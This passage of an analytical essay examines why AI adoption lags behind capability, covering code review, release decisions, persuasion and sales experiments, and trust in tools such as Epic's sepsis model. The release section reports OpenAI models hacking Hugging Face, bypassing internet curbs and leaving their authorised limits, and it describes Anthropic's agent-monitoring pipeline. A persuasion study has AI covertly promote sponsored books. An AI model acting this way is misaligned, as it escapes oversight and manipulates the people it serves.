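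*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such business, a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with how output changed among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same that month.

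The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 in early 2025, while the share that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%, while stricter methods gave average gains of 14% to 18%, which were not statistically significant by the usual standard. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and their output nearly doubled only after about nine months of use. Automated research therefore has its own deployment lag, even at a company that doesn't limit spending on AI tools.

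The number of pull requests tripled, but the wait for each one did not get shorter. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took 22% longer from first commit to completion than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. A company can therefore finish far more work in a year while each piece takes longer. This is easy to miss in counts of output, including the release figures from GitHub.

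The company eventually handed much of the reviewing to AI too. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses many problems that take longer to appear. The bottleneck moved quickly once the company was willing to let AI check AI's work, so part of what looked like a technical limit was a decision about how much people should check.

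### Less tailoring for each customer

More general models could also shorten both product development and integration by saving work that developers now repeat for each customer. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in AI methods as a ladder of generality, where each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. With machine learning, programmers no longer had to work out the logic of each task, though they still had to collect examples. Large language models have since made a translation app relatively trivial to build.

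Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this trend extends to every product. Social media companies use increasingly general models to recommend posts, but the surrounding software, including the business rules and user interface, can still run to about a million lines. This objection was stronger before AI could write most of a company's code. Deciding what the rules should be is harder than writing the code, and often depends on unwritten knowledge that differs between organisations.

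The AI Futures Project argues that general models can fit into existing work with almost no integration, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. A hospital that bought an older prediction tool had to hire computer experts to connect it and send doctors for training, whereas a doctor can just describe a case to a chatbot. A general model avoids most of this tailoring when it only gives advice and a person carries the information between the chatbot and the patient's record. It avoids much less if it is to read the record and order tests itself, because someone still has to connect it, give it permissions and decide who answers for its mistakes.

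### Learning from real use

Some product development has to wait for experience of real use, which is why self-driving cars took so much longer to develop than AlphaZero. AlphaZero could practise as fast as its computers could run the games, the winner was clear as soon as each game ended, and losing did no harm. A self-driving car has to gain experience in real traffic, where its mistakes can kill people.

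Narayanan and Kapoor think the same problem affects less dangerous work. An AI agent that books travel or answers customers makes less serious mistakes than a self-driving car, but they are still too serious for it to learn freely by trial and error. Developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry, or even in each organisation, and privacy rules may stop them from pooling what they find.

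The wait depends on how much experience the system needs and how quickly it can get it:

waiting time = experience needed ÷ experience gained per month.

Safety and privacy limit how much experience a system gains each month. The AI Futures Project replies that it expects systems to need less experience as research advances, because they will learn more from each example. It sees no reason for this progress to stop at the human level. It also notes that some products already gain experience very quickly, since ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day. If a system needed a tenth of the experience, gathering it would take a tenth as long, even under the same safety rules.

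This reply covers skills that can be learned through practice, but some results take a fixed time to appear, such as whether a treatment prevents a relapse within a year. The reply also depends on a forecast of when AI will learn as quickly as people do, and how fast people learn to drive is little evidence about that.

The pattern of recent discoveries supports the claim that feedback matters. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most AI-enabled discoveries have come in areas where people can check the answer relatively quickly. In mathematics, AI agents have been solving several of the long-standing Erdős problems a month. Anthropic also reports that Claude can match or outperform leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. A laboratory still has to make and test such a protein, which takes longer than checking a proof by computer.

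Developers can simulate some of the experience they need. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns. AI systems posing as talkative users could have exposed this fault before release. It would be much harder to simulate how an office changes its habits over the months after a product arrives.

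### The developer's decision to release

Customers can adopt a new model only after its developer decides to release it. Anthropic's research staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, when they answered the company's poll. METR tested an early version that month and added it to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May. On 9 June Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, its safety report on two later models.

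About three months separated Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview from its safety report on Fable 5. Some of that time may have gone into further training, so the gap may overstate how long the decision took. Still, Anthropic's chart of coding output marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. The lag had nearly ended for the company's researchers while others were still waiting for access.

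OpenAI's release decisions became harder in the second half of 2026. The company paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

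A second, wider pause followed within weeks. It covered training, evaluation and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

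A two-week pause in training delays the next model by roughly two weeks. Shelving a model that is ready for testing is more serious, because its deployment lag keeps growing indefinitely. Automated research was also part of the cause, since an AI that does research has to run programs and use tools, and OpenAI's agents had misused those abilities.

Faster research could lengthen the release decision by giving safety teams more models to check. Suppose a team needs two months to assess a model. It can keep up if a new model arrives every three months, but if one arrives every month, it can assess only half of them. A sensible developer would skip the older models and assess the latest, so the models it released might wait no longer than before, but many others would never be released. The wait would grow if more capable models also needed longer assessments, which seems likely if their mistakes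 can do more damage.

AI can do some of this checking too. Mint reports that Anthropic's automated monitor examines every action by agents on its most-used internal platform before they carry it out. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people, so the human workload need not grow in step with the number of agents. In one week of July, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development on safety work. IT之家 reports the company's caution that safety research often needs less computing than training does, so this share is a poor guide to the total effort. But automated checks can speed up a release only if the people responsible are willing to rely on them.

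Some developers have released models with very little checking. The AI Futures Project describes how the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The company withdrew it but soon put it back. Competition may push other developers to do the same, so faster research will not necessarily lengthen checking everywhere. The delays at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that faster research can lengthen checking for the most capable models, at least when a developer has recently seen one break out of its limits.

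## Whether AI can sell to the people who decide

Once a developer releases a system, customers still have to agree to buy it. In *The real AI deploys itself*, Krueger expects AI to persuade them by being a great salesperson with outstanding emotional intelligence. How well the evidence supports him depends on what the AI is asking people to do. Changing an opinion costs nothing, a small donation costs a little, and a consumer purchase usually costs more. A business contract is harder still to win, because several people may have to approve it and then work with the product. Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured opinions, the least similar of these to a business contract.

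### Changing an opinion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against an unusually strong set of human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI persuader. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI. A persuader's effect is how much more opinions moved than in a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

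The researchers gave the human side several advantages. Some persuaders were ordinary Prolific users, but others had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics that every group argued. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how close they came to AI's performance, and the best also won prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment added canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

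| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

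The AI persuaders, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved opinions by about 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and in their main analysis none matched the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

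Studying their opponent did not help the debaters much. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they used about 54% more checkable claims, but they became only 1 point more persuasive, which was not statistically significant. Measured against the AI systems in each experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table uses AI's average across all three experiments.)

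Most of AI's lead seems to come from speed. AI replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

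This is a different strength from the emotional intelligence Krueger has in mind, but it would still be useful in selling. A small firm might wait a week for an engineer to answer a technical question, while AI could answer that question and the next ten in one sitting. But AI may lose some of this advantage in a meeting, where it has to speak at a pace people can follow, and buyers may give less weight to a fluent pitch from someone who profits from the sale.

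The participants also differed from business buyers, having volunteered for paid conversations with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that experienced salespeople, or people the audience already trusts, might do better than the persuaders they tested. AI's lead was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Professional buyers often know their field well, so AI would probably have less of an advantage with them, though the difference here was modest.

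The effects also faded. The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Fading hardly matters if a customer buys during the conversation, but if a company takes half a year to decide, the seller would have to keep going back to the same people. AI could do that cheaply, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

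### A signature or a small payment

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well AI and human canvassers solicited small donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation with one of these canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence.

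The AI's threefold lead over professional canvassers on their own cause is impressive, though the canvassers would probably have done better talking than typing. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic, which gives some support to Krueger's claim about emotional intelligence. But when participants received a second £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations. The AI had not turned people into regular donors, and a company that sells software by subscription would want customers who keep paying.

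AI can also persuade people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI tried to persuade them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The AI's attempts raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a neutral conversation. The eight petitions covered subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare.

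These petition experiments also give a reason not to infer sales from changes in opinion. The versions of AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Supplying information about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

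AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but it won signatures mainly from those who already did. If the same is true of business buyers, AI would be most useful with a manager who already likes a product but has not got round to ordering it. Some of the time spent in the decision stage is surely this kind of delay, which a well-timed conversation could remove. A manager who doubts that the product works is harder to sell to, because the seller has to change the manager's mind and then get a decision.

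### Acting against one's own interest

These results bear on a prediction Narayanan and Kapoor make in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading listeners to act against their own interests, particularly when those trained people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

The world-champion debaters and professional canvassers were trained, but they worked alone, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not let them paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. Since speed explains much of AI's lead, a team with a good file of prepared answers might have closed a large part of the gap.

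The experiments also didn't ask anyone to act seriously against their own interest. Changing one's opinion on a policy requires no sacrifice, and signing a petition one already supports requires hardly any. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test, in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. A £1 donation is an even weaker test. Neither set of experiments meets the prediction's conditions, so neither refutes it.

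The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that humans already persuade about as well as is possible, and that people's slowness matters in few real tasks. Yet AI beat some of the world's best debaters by a clear margin, apparently because it was faster. The two did leave some room for this in their essay, writing that it is unclear how much allowance to make for people's limited patience.

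In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that human ability includes skill with tools, so better AI can improve both sides of the comparison. A salesperson who uses AI to draft answers would then count as human. The prediction may still hold under this definition, but the definition doesn't affect the deployment lag. If salespeople using AI can get a decision in half the time, the lag shrinks as much as it would if AI achieved the same result alone.

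The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that events are already proving the prediction wrong. Its evidence includes an experiment in which GPT-4 won most one-to-one debates against people when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. A debate about opinions does not test self-interest either. The essay also cites suicides linked to chatbots, which are much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But these cases do not compare AI with a trained person, so they cannot show that AI is more persuasive.

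Debt collection comes closer to a fair test, because the borrower has to pay real money. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Chinese online lender that used both people and AI to phone borrowers who had missed a payment. In a randomised experiment, people made all the calls to one group of borrowers. AI called the other group from the second to the fifth day after the missed payment, and people took over on the sixth.

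By the fifth day, AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers had. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise an AI that they would pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that breaking a promise to a machine feels less shameful. After human callers took over from the AI, they closed most of the gap, but 0.8 points remained after a month and barely shrank over the next 11 months. In each of the following 12 months, borrowers whom AI had called were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to pay late.

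The lender also left debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less with AI permanently. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below this limit with debts just above it, which people took over from AI within six days. AI was 9 percentage points behind after a month and still about 5 behind after a year. With the most creditworthy borrowers, who may only have needed a reminder, AI did nearly as well as people.

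The calls date from 2021 to 2023, and the software was much more primitive than a current language model. It sorted each answer into one of seven categories and replied from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. Repaying a debt also isn't clearly against a borrower's interest, since defaulting brings penalties and makes it harder to borrow again. So the result is weak evidence about what AI can do in 2026. But the lasting damage matters to anyone who plans to have AI make the first approach and people follow up, because a clumsy first contact may make the customer harder to win over.

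An AI caller can be worth using even if it is less effective than a person. After subtracting wages, Choi and colleagues found that AI was as cost-effective as people on smaller debts, but not on larger ones. Software companies might likewise use AI to sell to customers too small to justify a salesperson's time, who might otherwise hear about a product years later or never.

### Closing a consumer sale

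*Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment on automated telephone sales, in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a loan renewal offer from a chatbot or a human caller. Chatbots that did not say they were machines sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start of the call that the caller was a machine cut purchases by about 80%.

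The customers rated the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic when they knew it was a machine, even though its abilities were the same. The penalty was smaller if the disclosure came later in the call or if the customer had used AI before. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the penalty has probably shrunk. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling written political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This does not show that the penalty has gone, because reading a labelled message is different from staying on the phone with a machine that called uninvited.

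These calls were also easy sales. They were tightly structured, and Choi and colleagues describe the loan offer as attractive and note that customers decided within about a minute. A hospital choosing software to read its patients' scans will take longer to decide.

A more recent experiment distinguishes steering a shopper towards one product from getting the shopper to buy at all. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. They secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five current AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

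| Shopping method | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| AI with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| AI with instructions to promote them and hide the intention | 40.7% |

Participants who talked to an AI instructed to promote sponsored books were nearly three times as likely to choose one as those who used the search page. Warnings and labels made little difference. Few participants noticed the promotion, and when the AI was instructed to hide it, only about 15% reported any bias.

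Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the conversations would raise this share, but the AI changed which book people wanted without making them more likely to choose a book over the dollar. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a promotional AI.

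For the deployment lag, getting people to buy at all matters far more than steering them toward a particular product. If two AI companies both send AI salespeople to the same hospital, the better one may win the order, but the hospital might sign on the same day as it would have otherwise. Companies can do a great deal of this competitive selling without shortening the lag. The experiment is a weak test of whether AI can create new buyers, though, because the researchers told the AI to promote particular books and never asked it to talk anyone out of taking the dollar.

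### Winning a contract that several people must approve

None of these experiments involved a purchase that several people had to approve. INFORMS's *Beyond Use Cases* (2025), a practical advice article from a professional society for operations research, gives three reasons business sales are harder: several people have a say, the decision takes a long time, and the seller often has to adapt the product to the customer. It mentions an estimate that AI could automate up to 40% of sales tasks, but describes many sales organisations as struggling to get beyond small trials of AI.

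It gives mundane reasons. Companies have not recorded enough about their customers and past sales calls for the AI to work from, and new tools do not connect to the databases where salespeople keep their contacts. Staff who save time with AI get little guidance on how to use that time. Sellers therefore have to get through their own deployment lag before they can use AI to shorten their customers'. AI companies may do this faster than most, since they have the engineers and an obvious reason to show customers that their products work.

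The same article predicts that people will remain better at building relationships with executives and handling the politics inside a customer's organisation. It presents no experimental evidence for this, and AI has already seemed more empathetic than many people expected. Still, a salesperson who has known a buyer for ten years has an advantage that the debaters and canvassers, who were talking to strangers, did not have.

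Some companies already let AI negotiate contracts. Walmart, for instance, has used software from Pactum to negotiate terms with suppliers. This is good evidence that firms will settle terms with a machine. It is much weaker evidence about whether a machine can win over a reluctant customer, because the AI acts for the buyer and the suppliers already want Walmart's business.

The earlier example of five people who could each block a purchase used invented success rates, and the opinion experiments supply measured ones. Suppose that three people must approve a contract, that all of them start out opposed, and that AI wins over each one independently at the 48% rate that Hackenburg and colleagues found among opponents of a policy. The chance of winning all three is

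0.48 × 0.48 × 0.48 ≈ 11%.

The best rate for any group of human persuaders is 34%, which gives a seller about a 4% chance of success. AI nearly triples that chance, but the seller still fails almost nine times out of ten.

The real numbers could be better or worse. Colleagues talk to each other, so the first person AI persuades may help persuade the rest, and a seller can come back with a better offer. But agreeing to a policy in a survey is much easier than spending a department's budget, and even three enthusiastic managers would still have to get the organisation's formal approval for the purchase.

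A manager's own interests may also differ from the organisation's. A purchase could help the firm but shrink the manager's team, or leave them with the blame if it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction matters most in these cases, because most customers benefit from a useful product and don't have to be persuaded to act against their interests. If AI is no better than a trained person at persuading someone to accept a personal loss, a few such managers could hold up a sale that everyone else wants.

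### What more selling effort achieves

Even an AI salesperson no better than a human one could do far more selling. It could approach thousands of customers at once, and follow up with each of them every week. Economists measure the value of extra effort with an elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when selling effort rises by 1%. In *Personal Selling Elasticities* (2010), Albers, Mantrala and Sridhar combined many earlier estimates and arrived at about 0.31. If the elasticity stays the same at every level of effort, then

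new sales ÷ old sales = (new effort ÷ old effort)^0.31.

Doubling the effort raises sales by about 24%. Ten times the effort roughly doubles them, since 10^0.31 is about 2.04, and a hundred times the effort multiplies them by about 4.2. To sell ten times as much, a company would need nearly 1,700 times the effort.

The invented firm's decision takes 7 of the 24 months in its lag. If sales double only because each customer decides in half the time, tenfold selling effort would cut the decision from 7 months to 3.4 and the whole lag from 24 months to 20.4. If research and product development were also ten times faster, the quicker decision would cut the lag from 13.2 months to 9.6. The assumption about sales is generous, because sales can also double when the seller wins customers from its rivals or finds customers who would otherwise never have bought, and neither shortens the wait of a customer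 who was already deciding.

It is doubtful whether the formula works at all for such a large change. Such estimates come from companies that employed somewhat more or fewer salespeople, none of which could suddenly do ten times as much selling for little extra money. A buyer who welcomes a second call may block the number after the tenth. The formula also puts no upper limit on sales, even though a market has only so many customers. And if every AI company increases its effort tenfold, each buyer receives ten times as many pitches with no more time to consider them.

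Getting decision-makers' attention may be the hardest part of selling to them. Participants in these persuasion experiments were paid for their time, whereas busy executives will not usually give an unknown seller 14 minutes. In the petition experiments, all eight strategies worked fairly well, and the researchers concluded that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all. Hackenburg and colleagues also expect online platforms to demand more proof of identity as AI improves, which would make it harder for AI sellers to reach people.

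The formula could also be too pessimistic. It treats extra effort as more conversations of the same quality, but AI might also make each conversation better, as it did in the donation experiment. Companies now ration their salespeople, sending them to the customers most likely to buy large amounts. A small clinic may never have had a visit from anyone who could explain how a product would fit its work, so one good conversation there could achieve more than a tenth call to a large hospital.

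Evidence from medicine suggests that marketing can speed up adoption even among cautious professionals. In the 1950s, the sociologists Coleman, Katz and Menzel studied how doctors in several American towns began to prescribe tetracycline, then a new antibiotic. They credited much of its spread to doctors influencing one another. In *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001), Van den Bulte and Lilien added data on how heavily drug companies had advertised. Once they controlled for this, the apparent influence of colleagues disappeared.

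This reanalysis supports Krueger up to a point. If doctors respond to advertising when they choose a drug, selling can influence expert buyers. But the study is observational, and ruling out one explanation does not show how many months the advertising saved. Prescribing a drug is also a much simpler decision than buying an AI system. A doctor could give tetracycline to one patient, see within days whether it worked, and go back to an older drug if it did not. More selling is most likely to shorten the lag for AI products that one professional can try and abandon as easily.

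## Trust, evidence and track record

A salesperson can convince a buyer that a product works without giving the buyer a good reason to believe it. The persuasion experiments suggest that AI could persuade more people than human sellers can, as Krueger predicts in *The real AI deploys itself*. But the deployment lag does not end when the buyer signs a contract. A hospital that quickly buys a bad product and switches it off six months later has not shortened its lag.

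### Why a better pitch can prove less

Suppose that half the products on a market are good and half are bad, and that a buyer cannot tell which is which before hearing the pitch. An ordinary salesperson convinces the buyer 90% of the time when the product is good and 30% of the time when it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a product is good, given that the pitch convinced the buyer, is

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 75%.

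Now suppose that a far more persuasive AI makes the pitch. It convinces the buyer 99% of the time when the product is good and 95% of the time when it is bad, so the chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%.

The buyer may feel just as sure as before but has learned almost nothing. Of 200 products, the ordinary salesperson would sell 90 good ones and 30 bad ones, while the AI would sell 99 good ones and 95 bad ones.

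AI would make pitches more informative if it mainly helped the sellers of good products. If it convinced buyers 99% of the time when the product was good but only 10% of the time when it was bad, a convinced buyer would be right 91% of the time. The opinion experiments give little reason to expect such a gap, since listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

A sensible buyer would give less weight to pitches as they became easier to produce, and employers did so on Freelancer.com, a website for hiring people for short online jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on the site from January 2021 to July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. Each application contains a price and a short written proposal, and they used a language model to score how closely the proposal was tailored to the job.

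Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it took effort, and applicants who made more effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted who would do the job well. Proposals from the website's own AI writing tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for those written before ChatGPT.

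Employers relied more on track records instead. A reputation score one standard deviation higher had been worth as much to them as a price about $28 lower, and this rose to $46. But reputation was an imperfect substitute. In Galdin and Silbert's model of the market before ChatGPT, everything employers could see about applicants apart from their proposals and prices, including their reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. In their simulation of a market without informative proposals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

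Yet the share of jobs for which employers hired someone fell by only about 3%, even though applications per job more than doubled. Employers can evidently lose a useful signal and keep making decisions at nearly the same rate, but with less information. These jobs paid only $30 to $250, however, so a bad choice cost little. A hospital has more to lose and might reasonably wait for better evidence.

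Other studies of job applications show mixed effects. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that, on the same website, access to the AI tool raised applicants' chances of hearing back from an employer. An individual seller can therefore gain from AI even as pitches in general become less informative. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved cover letters but did not lead to more interviews, and that recruiters who learned about the AI placed more value on excellent letters written by people. The economist Bo Cowgill, discussing his paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, says that the effect depends on conditions and that AI can sometimes reveal skill more clearly.

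### What only use can show

A track record is harder to fake than a pitch, but it takes many uses to build. Suppose that a product has worked *n* times in a row, and that each use is independent of the others. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still consistent with the record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

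(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A hundred trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Showing that a product fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one fails.

Running trials in parallel saves calendar time. A customer with 100 cases a day needs 30 days to reach 3,000, while 30 similar customers together need one day. AI companies should be good at this, since they can run as many copies as they have the computers for. But if a mistake comes to light only after a year, perhaps when an accountant closes the books, then trials that start today will take a year to produce an answer, no matter how many there are.

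The formula also assumes that trials are independent and that someone notices every failure. Three thousand cases at one hospital are weak evidence about a hospital with different patients and staff. If people notice only a fraction *d* of failures, the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *d*), so a product whose users notice half its failures needs about 6,000 trials with no noticed failure, instead of 3,000, to establish the same limit.

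Automated research adds another problem, because a new version of a product has no track record of its own. A buyer who insists on a year of trouble-free use can never get that for the newest model if the developer replaces its models every three months. Some of the earlier models' record should carry over, but the buyer has to judge how much.

Some buyers respond by staying with an older model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology chiefs at large companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, only 46% of OpenAI's customers were using its latest models, and many companies kept older ones that worked well enough. The figure for Anthropic was 75%, so buyers do not always hold back. When they do, faster research widens the gap between the most capable models and those in use, but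 doesn't get better models adopted any sooner.

### Epic's two sepsis tools

Outside researchers have found that Epic's first sepsis tool fell short in hospitals. A standard measure of such tools is the chance that they score a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a review article, cites an outside study in which Epic's tool scored 0.63 and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results across several outside studies ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, so a good result at one hospital did not reliably predict a good result at another.

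In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the first outside test of this version at more than one health system, covering 227,091 patient visits at four American systems. This time the results largely matched Epic's figures. Epic had reported scores between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites, and Wong and colleagues found scores between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version also beat the old one at every site.

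The tool still needed a lot of local work. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Catching 60% required an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. A hospital that copied Michigan's threshold could get too many false alarms, while one that copied Emory's could miss many patients with sepsis. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the tool on its own patients.

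Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version of the tool, which performed poorly in several outside tests, and 731 were using the second by August 2025, before Wong and colleagues had published their results. The tool spread this widely even though Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, use the first version to explain why AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. It worked inside the hospitals' electronic records, which presumably made it easy to switch on, and Wong and colleagues add that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them first. The lack of evidence limited the tools' usefulness more than their adoption.

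The study's timing also suggests how much time AI could save. About four years passed between the second version's release and the publication of the results, but observing patients could have taken much less time. Emory recorded 54,420 visits in two months, and Michigan 32,642 in four. The last site finished collecting data in March 2025, the researchers analysed the data in July and August, and the journal published the results in February 2026. AI could help to organise such studies sooner, analyse the records as they arrive and write up the results. With that help, hospitals might have had good evidence within a year of installing the tool.

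### Faster ways to earn trust

How much a customer could learn from one of Krueger's free one-month trials depends on how often it uses the product. An office that gives an AI worker 150 tasks on each of 20 working days tests it 3,000 times. If every task succeeds, that is enough to show a failure rate below 0.1%. An office with ten tasks a day tests it only 200 times, so even if every task succeeds, it can rule out only failure rates above 1.5%.

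Someone has to check all this work, and at two minutes a task, checking 3,000 tasks takes 100 hours. Many buyers are short of time. In a survey of business buyers that Fortune (2026) reported in March, a third said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. The market was so crowded that 69% of the tools in the survey were mentioned only once.

Krueger's argument about scarce expert labour applies well to software testing, which is skilled work. AI could do much of it for buyers who can't spare the staff. Buyers would want a tester that didn't belong to the seller, and they would first have to be convinced it was reliable. They could then use it on every product they considered.

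Hospitals can also run a tool silently, so that it makes predictions but sends no alerts. The sites in Wong and colleagues' study ran Epic's old version this way after switching to the new one. A silent trial puts no patient at risk and could start before the hospital buys the tool, but it cannot show whether doctors will ignore the alerts.

Guarantees could work faster still, because they can give a buyer evidence of quality before any trial begins. Suppose a good product fails 5% of its customers, a bad one fails 50%, and both sell for $50,000. A promise to pay $200,000 to each customer the product fails would cost the good seller an average of $10,000 per sale and the bad seller $100,000, so only the good seller can afford to make it. AI can write a guarantee in seconds but cannot make it cheaper to honour, so guarantees should remain useful evidence even when sales pitches do not.

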